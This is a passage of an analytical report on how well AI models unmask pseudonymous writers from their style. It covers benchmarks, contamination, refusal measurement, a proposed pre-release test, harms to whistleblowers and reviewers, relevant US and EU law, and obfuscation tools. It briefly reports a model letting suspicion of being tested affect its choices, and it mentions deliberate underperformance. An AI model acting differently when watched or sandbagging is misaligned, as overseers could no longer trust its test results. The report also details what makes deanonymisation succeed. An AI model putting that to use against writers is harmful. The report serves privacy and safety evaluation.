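One way to measure the capability is to find people who have publicly linked their accounts, delete the links, and see whether a model can restore them. The difficulty of the test depends on what the tester deletes. In the Hacker News experiments, Lermen and colleagues removed details that would lead straight to the profile's owner in a web search. They deleted even the names of code repositories and replaced the names of unusual projects with general descriptions, but kept colleagues' names and local cafés. Nobody knows whether a careful pseudonymous writer leaves more clues than that or fewer. People who openly link their accounts are also probably less guarded in their other posts.

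Even this answer key can be incomplete. The researchers found four extra accounts that apparently belonged to people in the test but that those people had not linked. If the researchers had missed them, the test would have counted a correct match to one of these accounts as an error.

Splitting each person's posting history in two gives thousands of pairs known to come from the same person, and doesn't favour people who reveal their names. But these people had no reason to hide the link between the two halves, whereas the owner of a secret second account may change subject or tone. The method also favours people who post a lot. For the one-year-gap experiment, Lermen and colleagues kept only Reddit accounts with at least 200 comments over at least three years, and placed the gap to make the smaller half as large as possible. For the film experiment, they kept only users who had mentioned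 at least one film in both halves.

Tests on private texts with known authors can be closer to real unmasking. The ICML reviewers, for example, wrote anonymously and expected to stay so. However, only someone who already knows who wrote each text can run such a test, so the texts tend to come from one profession or a few volunteers, who may be unusually easy or hard to recognise.

Texts published after a model's release are much easier to collect and cover more kinds of writing. Most carry a name or username, so their authors had little reason to disguise anything. These texts also go out of date, because the next model may have trained on them. Within a single study, a text can be too recent for one model to have trained on but not for another. Of the public texts that Desai and colleagues collected, 8% were older than GPT-6.1 Sol, 23% were older than Gemini 4 Argon, and 28% were older than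 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. AI-generated text is also a growing problem for this method. If people write less of their own text each year, models will seem to get worse at recognising them.

Most of these biases probably make people look easier to find than they are. Testing one text at a time has the opposite effect, since an investigator may have hundreds of texts from a real account.

### Contamination

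A test is contaminated if the model's training data contained the answers. Testers can rarely determine this from developers' disclosures. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, covers the types and quantities of training data, but a tester can't use it to find out whether one blogger's posts were included.

A model can use an author's published work to recognise who wrote a text that was not in its training data, as happened with Kelsey Piper's drafts. The test should measure this ability, so the test text has to be new to the model, while the author's other writing should be as available to it as it would be in real life. Excluding every author with work in the training data would prevent leaks, but it would also remove the cases that show this ability.

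The models in the matching experiments have probably trained on the Hacker News and Reddit accounts used to test them. Lermen and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the danger any smaller, since a real attacker would use the same models. That argument holds only for platforms whose posts are in the training data, and accuracy could be lower for a private support group or a company's internal messages.

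Desai and colleagues offer one check on contamination. Three of their models did better on the private reviews than on the public stories and Reddit comments, so leaked answers can't be the main reason for the models' success. The comparison does not measure how much leaks contribute, because reviewers, novelists and Reddit users differ in many other ways. A better check would use two texts by each writer on similar subjects, one from before the model's training ended and one from after its release, and measure how far accuracy falls on the later text.

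### AuthBench and PAN

Public benchmarks for authorship already exist. The largest recent one for comparing methods across languages and genres is AuthBench, which Huang and colleagues released in September 2026. It contains 428,150 texts by 153,825 people. About 41% of the texts come from social media, 30% from literature and 17% from news. Most have between 11 and 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

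AuthBench has a retrieval task and a verification task. Huang and colleagues call retrieval "open-world", although the software searches a pool of texts. They report how often a right text is in the top five, and they also report the mean reciprocal rank. Each search gets 1 point if the highest-ranked right text is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these points.

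ROC-AUC, one of the scores for verification, is the probability that the software rates a random pair of texts by the same author as more similar than a random pair by different authors. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best model at retrieval had about twice the error rate of the best verifier on verification, so doing well on one task doesn't guarantee doing well on the other.

PAN is a long-running series of competitions in which research teams test their software on the same data. Its 2021 verification task used English fan fiction. The 2022 and 2023 tasks were more demanding because they compared different kinds of writing or speech by the same people, such as essays and emails, but each had only 112 authors. PAN also rewards software for leaving hard cases unanswered, using a score called c@1:

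c@1 = (1/n) × (c + u × c/n)

Here n is the number of pairs, c the number of right answers and u the number left unanswered. Software that gets 70 of 100 pairs right and 10 wrong, and leaves 20 unanswered, scores 0.84. If it guessed on those 20 and got half right, it would score 0.80.

These benchmarks are good for comparing methods, but they leave out much of what matters in real unmasking. A correct answer links texts to each other without naming their author. AuthBench barely tests the effect of archive size, since it has an average of 2.8 texts per author because Huang and colleagues capped each person's share to stop prolific writers from dominating. They also tested models by converting each text into an embedding and comparing distances, which doesn't show what a chatbot would answer if asked for a name. They acknowledge that language, genre and length vary together in the data, so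 a low score for one language may reflect the kind of text collected in it.

### Choices that change the result

A single accuracy figure mixes the names a model gives with high confidence with its guesses. Recall at a fixed high precision is more useful, because it measures what share of people an investigator could find while rarely being wrong. Existing results can sometimes be roughly converted to this measure. If only answers with at least 25% confidence count, Fable 5.2's 27% accuracy on the public texts becomes a recall of about 22% at roughly 87% precision.

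Measuring high precision requires a large test. When Lermen and colleagues identified 45.1% of 987 people at 99% precision, they had about 445 correct matches and at most four wrong ones. A few more errors would have forced a stricter threshold and lowered recall. Testers should also choose the threshold on one group of people and measure precision on another, or the threshold will be fitted to chance features of the test group. The test also needs writers who have no true match among the candidates, because without them it can't reveal whether a system names someone for every writer, even when no candidate is correct.

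Testers should break down results by how much each person has written and how well known they are. Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit comments ranged from 2% for people with no posts in the same forum over the previous year to 69% for people with more than 500. A tester could get almost any average between those figures by choosing different users.

Post counts are only a rough guide to how much a model has learned about someone. Desai and colleagues also asked models to rate how familiar a name or username was, from 0 to 3. Opus 5.5's familiarity ratings separated the Reddit accounts it could identify from the others with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for post counts. The ratings are easy to collect and require no access to the training data. But a developer could train a model to deny familiarity with private individuals, which would lower the ratings without removing what the model had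 learned, so a safety test also needs a measure that doesn't rely on the model's self-report.

The test should control for topic separately. Each writer should supply a text on an unfamiliar subject, and the writers with no match should include people who share a job or hobby with those the model might know. Without this overlap, a model that recognises only a writer's job or hobby would seem to recognise the individual.

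Testers also have to decide whether the model may use tools such as web search. A test without search isolates what the model remembers. Allowing search gives a better idea of what an investigator could do, but the test then needs unpublished texts, because the model can look up the byline of a public text, even a new one.

Reasoning effort matters most for people who are only slightly familiar to the model. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at low effort to 38% at maximum effort, while for very familiar accounts it stayed near 90%. A test at the default setting could therefore miss people whom a user would identify by raising the effort. Defaults also differ between models. In their main test, Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 at high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium. This probably explains little of the gap between the two models' results,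 since Fable 5.2 did almost equally well at medium and high effort when the researchers varied its effort on a smaller set of Reddit comments.

### Refusals

A model that refuses to name an author may still be able to identify them. If a tester counts refusals as wrong answers, training the model to refuse will look like a loss of ability, even though the model might name the author if the question were rephrased.

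Missing answers can greatly lower a model's measured score. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for about a quarter of the Reddit comments when the researchers used Claude Code, but for only about 1% when they used the API. If it could have named 31% of the writers and refused at random, its score in Claude Code would have fallen to about 23%, even though its ability was unchanged. Testers should therefore record separately whether the model named somebody, declined for lack of evidence, refused on principle, or never answered because the provider blocked the request.

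*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a similar problem that evaluators had with an earlier model. In Claude Code, some requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Through the API, the same kind of request produced a refusal. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured what a customer would get, including refusals and substitutions. For unmasking, a developer needs the first figure to see how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, and the second to see how well they work.

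Refusal rates measured in tests may also differ from those in ordinary use if the model suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of behavioural audits, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. Those audits covered behaviour in general, and Anthropic said little about how the awareness changed it. Suspecting a test probably affects measurements of capability less than measurements of refusal, unless the model deliberately underperforms.

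### A proposal for a pre-release test

A developer could combine these published methods into a test to run before each major release. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are judgement calls.

An independent organisation would recruit 1,600 consenting writers, 400 in each of four groups:

- People who have published almost nothing, as a control
- Small archives, up to 10,000 words of public writing across all accounts
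- Medium archives, from 10,000 to 100,000 words
- Large archives, above 100,000 words

Each writer would supply two unpublished texts of about 500 words, one on a usual subject and one on a subject they have never written about in public. Some would also disclose to the organisation a real second account that they have kept separate. The list linking these accounts to their owners would provide the answer key that other tests lack. Because the list would also be dangerous, the organisation would hold it and tell the developer only how many answers were right.

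In each group, 100 people would be used to set the confidence threshold and the other 300 to measure the results. If the model correctly named none of the 300, its true rate of correct identification would be unlikely to exceed 1%.

The developer would run the test with tools off, with web search on, and as a matching task whose candidates are all panel members. It would use low and maximum reasoning effort, and test both the model version intended for release and one without refusal training. Computing would cost far less than recruiting and protecting the panel. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each profile their web-searching agent investigated, so a run covering 1,200 people would cost at most about $4,800.

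The developer would commit in advance to the following responses. The recall figures are for the version without refusal training, measured at 90% precision in whichever setting gives the highest recall.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Recall of 2% or more for small archives (6 of 300 people) | No general release until outside testers confirm that safeguards bring the figure below 2% |
| Recall of 10% or more for medium archives (30 people) | Refusal training and monitoring for bulk unmasking in place at release |
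| Recall of 50% or more for large archives (150 people) | Public warning, with results by archive size |
| Confident names for more than 1% of the control group (over 3 people) | Public warning that confident answers may accuse the wrong person |

The strictest limit protects people with small archives because they have the most reason to think they are safe. Current models might already exceed it. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 13% of comments by Reddit users with 1 to 50 recent posts in the same forum, though some of those users have surely written far more elsewhere. Committing to the limits before the test matters more than their exact values, because a developer that has seen the results will be tempted to choose limits its model meets.

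The panel would also be biased. Whistleblowers and people hiding from a violent partner are unlikely to volunteer, and a text written for a test may be less personal than a real post. With 300 people per group, the test could establish 99% precision only if the model named nearly all of them correctly.

### What developers report

Developers already use thresholds for other dangers, and they publish system cards that describe a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability and that OpenAI strengthened its protections as a result. Developers could also set a threshold for unmasking authors and strengthen protections when a model meets it.

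The most prominent safety findings concern other risks. Anthropic discusses alignment and cyberattacks in its executive summary for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model and Fable has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the system card under headings that include biological threats, autonomy, malicious influence campaigns and prompt injection.

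Developers may still test for unmasking. Mowshowitz concentrates on what is new in each system card, and a privacy test could come under a broad heading such as "Safeguards and Harmlessness". Only a search of the full cards, including Google's for the Gemini 4 models, could settle the question. But Desai and colleagues cite only academic studies, and no developer's system card, in their review of earlier work on identifying human authors. They told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication.

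### Research ethics

Ethics boards approved both main studies, at the University of Maryland for Desai and colleagues and at ETH Zurich for Lermen and colleagues. Such boards mainly protect the people whose data a study uses. Under US federal rules, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. Approval in Maryland therefore does not mean that anybody weighed the danger to bloggers whom someone might later unmask using the findings, and that judgement falls largely to the researchers.

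For the ICML reviews, the Maryland team sent model providers only the text of each review and checked the answers on their own computers. They used providers that either kept no data or had agreed not to train on it. They published only aggregate results for the reviews, not the models' predictions of who wrote each one. This protects the reviewers but prevents outsiders from checking whether the mistakes affect some kinds of people more than others.

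Lermen and colleagues withheld more. They printed the instructions for some steps of the Reddit experiment, but not their matching code, datasets or the details of the web-searching agent. They say this is because the data consist of real people's profiles and working code would make it trivial to attack others.

This makes the results hard to replicate. Nobody outside the team can rerun the agent on a newer model, or count the false alarms behind the claim that the attack still works when only one query in 10,000 has a match. The team also argues that any moderately sophisticated attacker could already do the same with public tools, which weakens the case for withholding the code. Withholding it is consistent with that argument if the code would mainly help less skilled people, such as a jealous former partner, but the code will become less useful to attackers as models become easier to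 direct.

The case for withholding the profiles is stronger. Their owners never agreed to take part, and a published dataset would preserve posts they might later delete. Huang and colleagues instead released AuthBench's texts and software for anyone to download, with codes in place of authors' names. That makes their scores easy to check but also gives attackers material to practise on. A consenting panel could avoid part of this conflict, because outside teams could submit their systems to the organisation that holds the key and receive only a score.

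## Who is harmed, and what does the law protect?

Tests of unmasking through writing style leave out most of the people it could hurt worst, such as whistleblowers and people hiding from a violent partner. The best evidence about harm therefore comes from people who lost their anonymity in other ways, such as a leak or a human investigation.

### Who relies on a pseudonym

Lermen and colleagues list activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers among those who depend on anonymity. Many people want it for more ordinary reasons, such as to complain about a manager, ask about an illness or criticise a senior colleague's paper. A reader's comment on Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* gives the example of a professional who wants to write anonymously about their dealings at a conference with somebody accused of misconduct. The reader points out that the software might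 then have only 50 or 100 names to consider.

In many such cases the searcher already knows a lot.

| Writer | Who might want the name | What they may already have |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | Employer | A staff list and years of work emails |
| Abuse survivor | Former partner | Private messages and her life history |
| Peer reviewer | Author of a rejected paper | A few likely names and their publications |
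| Political critic | Government | Legal powers and a large budget |
| Patient on a health forum | Advertiser or fraudster | Customer records or stolen data |

An employer or former partner trying to identify a pseudonymous author may have an easier task than the models in the published tests. The employer may already know that one of 60 employees wrote a post, and the former partner may have only one suspect. A survivor of abuse who has published nothing under her own name is fairly safe from a model that relies on recall of its training data, but a former partner may still identify her by comparing her posts with ten years of her messages.

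Other searchers are not looking for a particular person. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid for their web-searching agent, investigating 10,000 accounts would cost between $10,000 and $40,000. They expect that governments could use such tools against dissidents and journalists, advertisers could attach forum posts to customer profiles, and criminals could write scams tailored to each victim. They cite one experiment in which AI agents compiled comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets from public information and wrote phishing emails that worked about as well as those written by human experts. The experiment didn't test unmasking, but it suggests what a criminal could do after learning the name behind a pseudonym.

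### The OpenReview leak

Many machine-learning conferences manage peer review through the website OpenReview. In November 2025, a bug in the site let outsiders look up the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews. The leak shows what can happen when a large group of critics loses its anonymity at once, although it didn't involve writing style.

According to ICLR, the conference hit hardest, somebody collected the details of more than 10,000 of its papers, 45% of the total, and circulated them online. OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour after the organisers heard of it on November 27, but the data were already spreading. Early the next morning the organisers found that somebody had named the reviewers in public comments on 600 papers.

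People who were neither authors nor reviewers harassed, intimidated and tried to bribe several reviewers. The organisers also learned of possible collusion between authors and reviewers. In its later retrospective, ICLR reports that the threats and approaches made reviewers feel pressured to change their scores. The organisers froze the discussion, restored every review to its earlier state and gave each paper a new area chair. They banned the person who had spread the names.

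ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes the leak's effect on its process as very minor by comparison, and notes that nearly all of its reviews were already final. Exposure may be most dangerous while the exposed person can still change a decision.

The leak supplied correct names for everybody, whereas a language model supplies guesses, so an angry author might threaten the wrong person. But OpenReview could fix its bug, and the organisers had every known public copy of the data taken down by December 1. Nobody can protect reviews that are already public, as ICLR's are, in the same way, because anyone can paste one into a chatbot without the conference knowing.

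### Has a model's attribution hurt anyone?

Lermen and colleagues' paper lists stalking, government surveillance and doxxing (publishing somebody's private details to expose them) as potential harms, but cites no victim of any of them. Desai and colleagues measured how often models identify authors correctly and did not study what people do with the names. In the closest thing to a real case, researchers identified some of the scientists Anthropic had interviewed, but they relied on the content of the interviews and web searches rather than writing style, and they published no names.

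Claude recognised the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished drafts. She writes that many academics and industry researchers have reported similar experiences, some in the middle of a chat. Piper describes no harm to them beyond an unpleasant surprise, and Techdirt calls the evidence anecdotal.

None of this is a confirmed case of someone losing a job, or suffering violence or arrest, because a language model recognised their style. Such cases could have gone unnoticed, however. Unlike a subpoena or a leak, a question to a chatbot may leave no record outside the questioner's account and the provider's logs. An employer who recognised a woman's posts this way might dismiss her and tell her only that the company was restructuring.

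People already consult chatbots in authorship disputes that could ruin a reputation. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Desai and colleagues recount that *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, investigated by asking Claude whether AI had written it. The author was later cleared. An editor or employer could just as easily ask a chatbot which person wrote an anonymous complaint.

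### When unmasking serves the public

Pseudonyms also protect people who deceive or abuse others. One person may run a dozen accounts, known as sock puppets, to fake public support or keep harassing someone who has blocked them. A company may praise its own products under invented names, and a government may pay writers to pose as ordinary citizens of another country. Linking accounts is often the only way to expose these schemes, so a tool that endangers whistleblowers may also help victims of harassment.

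The best-known recent case of stylometry serving such a purpose concerns "Q", whose posts started the QAnon conspiracy theory. Q wrote 4,953 anonymous messages between late 2017 and late 2020, according to OrphAnalytics' *QAnon* (2021). Many readers believed that the messages came from a senior military insider. The FBI had labelled the movement a potential terrorist threat, and followers took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Q's identity mattered to the public because people believed the posts on the basis of Q's claim to inside knowledge.

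Two teams compared Q's messages with the writing of suspects, most of whom journalists or Q's followers had already named. OrphAnalytics, a Swiss company, tested six people. Cafiero and Camps (2023), in *Who could be behind QAnon?*, tested 13, including Donald Trump and members of his family. Their software learned how often each suspect used particular sequences of three characters. It then went through Q's messages in order, comparing 1,000 words at a time with each suspect's writing and moving forward 200 words at each step. This method can detect a change of author partway through.

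Both teams found a change around the start of 2018. The early messages most resembled the writing of a South African software developer who was one of Q's first promoters, and the later ones that of the man who ran the message board Q had just moved to. Both men deny being Q. The developer accepted that the styles were alike but said that reading Q had changed how he wrote, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Who is behind QAnon?*, a reprint of a February 2022 *New York Times* report. The researchers replied that they had included his tweets from Q's first days.

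Outside experts mostly accepted the findings. Patrick Juola, who had worked on the Rowling case, and David Hoover, who had tested Burrows's Delta, told the *Times* they found the work convincing. The forensic linguist Gerald McMenamin doubted that software could separate a writer's own habits from the cryptic voice adopted for Q.

The evidence against the developer is weaker than the news coverage suggests. Cafiero and Camps analysed a large collection of texts and a smaller, more uniform one, and the developer's early lead disappeared in the second. They trust the first result more because the smaller collection left out his book, so the software recognised him mainly by swear words and racist insults. They also mention an examination of Q's photographs that found all the originals came from one camera and most had been posted from one time zone in Asia, which points to a single author.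 Neither team could rule out someone not on its list.

Even so, both teams started with suspects whom other evidence had identified, published their methods and estimated their error rates. The *Times* also gave the two men a chance to respond. Someone who pastes a post into a chatbot doesn't have to do any of these things.

The search for Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, has relied on poorer evidence. In 2026 the journalist John Carreyrou argued in the *Times* that a British computer scientist was Nakamoto, which the man denies. Techdirt reports that computerised stylometry gave Carreyrou unsatisfactory results, so he compared vocabulary, spelling and misplaced hyphens by hand. Two years earlier an HBO documentary had named a Canadian developer, who also denied it and went into hiding because people assume that Nakamoto owns a fortune in bitcoin. At least one of these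 identifications must be wrong if Nakamoto was one person, and a false identification can be as dangerous to the person named as a true one.

### Anonymous speech in American law

The leading US case on anonymous writing is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). At a school meeting in Ohio in 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a proposed tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required campaign literature to carry the name and address of whoever was responsible for it, and fined her $100. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that applying this law to her leaflets violated the First Amendment. The majority described anonymity as "a shield from the tyranny of the majority" and cited the *Federalist* papers as an example of its value. It also accepted that a state may punish fraud and libel directly.

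The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers or newspapers. *McIntyre* limits the state's power to make people sign what they write, but it does not give anonymous writers a general right to stop others from identifying them.

A separate line of cases deals with lawsuits against anonymous internet users. A company that wants to sue a poster for defamation usually needs the platform or internet provider to hand over the poster's details, and it needs a court's help to force them. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court set conditions for giving that help:

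- The company must try to notify the poster and allow time to object.
- It must identify the exact statements it is suing over.
- It must produce enough evidence to support each element of its claim.
- The judge must then weigh the strength of the case and the need for the name against the poster's right to speak anonymously.

The court in *Dendrite* refused to identify the poster because the company had not shown that his messages had harmed it. Courts in several other states have adopted the *Dendrite* test or something close to it. Delaware's version, from *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), requires strong evidence but omits the final weighing.

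These protections depend on the company needing records that somebody else holds, but a language model can work from the public posts themselves. Suppose a hospital wants to know which of its nurses has been criticising it online. If it goes to court, the nurse gets a warning, the hospital has to show that it has a real case, and a judge weighs the two sides. If it uses a model instead, she gets no warning and the hospital doesn't have to show a judge that anything she wrote was false.

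A company might also use a model's guess to sue the suspected author by name and then demand an answer under oath about who wrote the posts. She could ask the judge for protection, but by then her name would already be in a public lawsuit.

Other laws apply after the unmasking. Stalking is a crime, and federal labour law protects many employees who discuss their working conditions together. But the victim has to discover what happened and prove it, which is difficult if the employer gives another reason for firing her.

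### Government demands to identify critics

The US government has recently made extensive use of legal demands to try to identify its critics. In 2025 and 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the deportation agency Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), sent technology companies hundreds of administrative subpoenas for details of accounts that had criticised ICE or reported where its agents were. Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of them, according to news reports collected by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026).

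DHS can issue such a subpoena without a judge's approval. The digital-rights group EFF explains that DHS can't use the subpoena to get the content of messages but has used it to seek names, addresses, IP addresses and login times. If a company refuses, DHS has to drop the demand or persuade a judge to enforce it. Several users who learned of the demands went to court, and DHS withdrew the subpoenas before a judge could rule. A lawyer told Frenkel and Isaac (2026), reporters at the *New York Times*, that this allows the department to keep issuing subpoenas and leaves private individuals with the burden of going to court. Some users get no chance to object before the company complies. EFF says in an open letter that this happened to a Cornell doctoral student after DHS sent Google a subpoena about the student in April 2025.

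The government has since turned to grand jury subpoenas, which prosecutors use to gather evidence before charging anyone. They are more secret and harder to challenge. *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (Trujillo, 2026) describes the case of a Reddit user who commented on a post about an immigration officer in Minnesota. DHS withdrew its subpoena after the user challenged it, and the government then obtained a grand jury subpoena for much of the same information. The case is now before a federal appeals court.

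In November 2026 four social media users, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), filed a class action to stop what they allege is a bad-faith investigation of ICE's critics. ACLU of DC's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) reports 35 subpoenas found so far and suggests the true number is much higher. The government has until December 14 to reply, and the judge will hear arguments on January 6, according to The Free Speech Center's *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026). One of the four had written "Burn ICE to the ground" after a shooting. The government may argue that such posts justify a criminal investigation. The First Amendment protects angry exaggeration but not genuine threats.

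Being identified can have consequences even without prosecution. NPR's *Judge blocks DHS from acting against a man over a harsh email* (2026) reports that federal agents came to the man's home five months after he sent the email to the head of ICE. A court has since barred the government from making further threats against him.

These disputes show how much users depend on companies to notify them and to insist on a court order, though none involves the analysis of writing style. An agency that ran a model on public posts would not need the company. The model's answer would be less reliable than an account's registration details, so agents would probably treat it as a lead and look for other evidence. The author might never learn of the search, and so might never have a chance to challenge it.

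### Cheap identification and European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It defines pseudonymous data more narrowly than everyday usage does. For example, a hospital pseudonymises its records if it replaces patients' names with codes and stores the key separately. A blogger's pen name is not quite the same thing, but the basic legal question in both cases is whether anybody can tell who the person is.

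Whether the law protects a person's data depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify that person. An analysis on Mondaq lists the relevant factors as cost, time, the technology available at the time of processing, and technological developments. The data fall outside the law only if the risk of identification is absent or insignificant. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort.

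The court returned to the question in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a collapsed Spanish bank. It passed some of these to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. People complained that the board had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments, and the EU's data protection supervisor agreed. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

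The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) gives three main conclusions. Opinions are necessarily closely linked to the people who hold them, so comments like these relate to their authors. Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But the board's duty to inform people depended on whether the board itself could identify them when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could later. The court sent the case back to the lower court.

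The same text can therefore be personal data for one organisation and not for another. A commentary in datenschutz notizen notes that the law still covers a recipient without the key if it could identify people by other reasonably available means. In 2019, when Deloitte received the comments, a consultancy had few such means. By 2026 it could ask a model who wrote each comment, or have an agent search for matching public complaints, for a few dollars at most. If that works for a particular author, the comment is arguably personal data for the consultancy too, even though the text and the law have not changed.

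Public chatbots also reduce the differences between organisations that the ruling relies on, because they give everyone who holds a text roughly the same means of identifying its author. This matters most for publishers of datasets. A European publisher of interviews like Anthropic's might owe legal duties only to the few participants whom a model could identify. It could not be sure in advance who they were, and a better model next year might identify more.

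In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this relative test into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not become personal data for one organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. This would most help organisations that hold text but have no practical way to identify its authors, a group that shrinks as models improve.

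The GDPR also restricts people who unmask pseudonymous writers. A company that uses a model to put names to forum posts needs a legal basis for doing so and must usually inform the people it names. It must also take reasonable steps to keep its data accurate, which is hard if it stores a model's guesses as facts. National laws make exceptions for journalism, which can cover investigations like the one into Q. The regulation does not cover purely personal activities, so it may not apply to a man who unmasks a former partner and tells nobody. He loses that exemption if he publishes her name online, but only once the name is public.

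## Can writers disguise their style?

Legal protection mostly begins after somebody has unmasked a writer. To prevent that, writers can try obfuscation, rewriting a text so that its author is harder to identify. This can work well against software that measures only style. Language models also use what a text is about, so a rewrite that keeps the meaning also keeps much of the evidence they use.

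### Disguise by hand

Narayanan wrote in 2012 that changing one's style by hand seemed to be enough to defeat stylometry, and experiments at the time supported him. For *Adversarial stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt collected ordinary writing from 57 people, who also wrote two short new passages. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, and in the other they narrated a day in their lives in the style of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*. The researchers then tested whether software trained on the ordinary writing could identify who wrote the new passages. The software had plenty of training text, since 45 of the writers had each supplied at least 6,500 words, according to *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021).

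Brennan and Greenstadt report an earlier version of the experiment in *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*. The software did no better than random guessing when participants hid their style, and imitating another author fooled it 68% to 91% of the time, depending on the technique it used. The participants knew nothing about stylometry and spent only 30 to 40 minutes on the task.

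These results may overstate how well the disguises worked. The new passages had set subjects, and a change of subject makes people harder to recognise even if they disguise nothing. The original experiment had no control group who described their neighbourhoods in their normal style, so it could not measure the effect of the disguise alone. Another team repeated the work in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2026). FORRT's *Adversarial stylometry*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed but lists the work as computationally reproducible.

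The participants had to maintain their disguise for only a few hundred words, but a blogger would have to maintain hers in every post for years, including posts written when she is angry or tired. She would probably return to her usual habits with function words when concentrating on her argument. If she did keep up the disguise, it would become a recognisable style of its own, and using it for two accounts could link them.

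### Rewriting by software

Software can rewrite a text without requiring the writer to concentrate on disguising their style, but early programs damaged the text. The simplest method was to translate it into another language and back. According to the survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), using one or two intermediate languages gave little anonymity, and using more garbled the meaning. A restaurant review in *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* (2014) began "The line was all the way down the block" after translation through three languages and "Line at the bottom of the box" after nine. Paid workers who revised such reviews hid the author better than translation did.

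Other programs replace words with near-synonyms, one at a time, until a classifier no longer identifies the author. But a text altered to fool one classifier may not fool another, and the writer cannot know which one an investigator will use.

Later methods generate new sentences. JAMDEC, from 2024, extracts keywords from the original, has a small language model write many passages that must contain them, and filters out the poor ones. StyleRemix, from the same year, adjusts chosen elements of a writer's style, for example by making unusually long and formal sentences shorter and more casual.

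All these methods have to balance privacy, meaning and fluency. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, measured all three on posts about financial hardship by 250 Reddit users. They compared JAMDEC with KiP, a language model trained to hide style, and RUPTA, which has a general-purpose model anonymise the text. An authorship program then took one rewritten post by each user and ranked all 250 users as its possible author, comparing it with a second rewritten post by each. Random guessing would put the right user in the top eight 3.2% of the time. Other software scored the rewritten posts out of 100 for meaning and fluency.

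| Version | Right user in top 8 | Meaning kept | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.6% | | |
| RUPTA | 40.6% | 71.1 | 79.7 |
| KiP | 17.6% | 65.4 | 63.2 |
| JAMDEC | 8.4% | 20.2 | 91.4 |

RUPTA kept most of the meaning but gave authors little protection. KiP hid them better but broke words into fragments such as "griev ing". JAMDEC protected authors best of the three, and its output was fluent but often off topic. One of its rewrites omitted the main point of the post, that the writer's mother had Parkinson's disease.

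Another approach tries to remove personal facts. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2025) uses two models in a loop. The first reads a text, guesses facts such as the author's age, home and job, and explains which clues it used. The second edits those clues, and the first guesses again. If Kit, the invented cook, mentioned her night shifts at a Cardiff hospital, the loop might reduce this to "work". The method protected privacy better than the commercial anonymisation tools of the time and kept the text more useful. But it can remove only the clues that the guessing model detects, and attackers now have much stronger models than those in the study.

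Language models have also made it easier to disguise style without ruining the text. Wang (2025), in *Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models*, tested models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. A plain instruction to write differently reduced the accuracy of attribution software to nearly chance while keeping the meaning. The small models consistently did better than far larger commercial ones, and adding personas or writing samples to the instructions often weakened the protection.

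Wang's results are encouraging for a writer whose employer uses conventional stylometry to pick an author from a staff list. They don't show how well rewriting works against a language model that can recognise an author's expertise and opinions.

### Rewriting against the models of late 2026

Desai and colleagues tested that case by having Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, with instructions to make the author's style less identifiable while keeping the content. They then asked Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 to identify the author from the rewritten versions. The table gives the percentage of correct names before rewriting and the average for the two rewritten versions.

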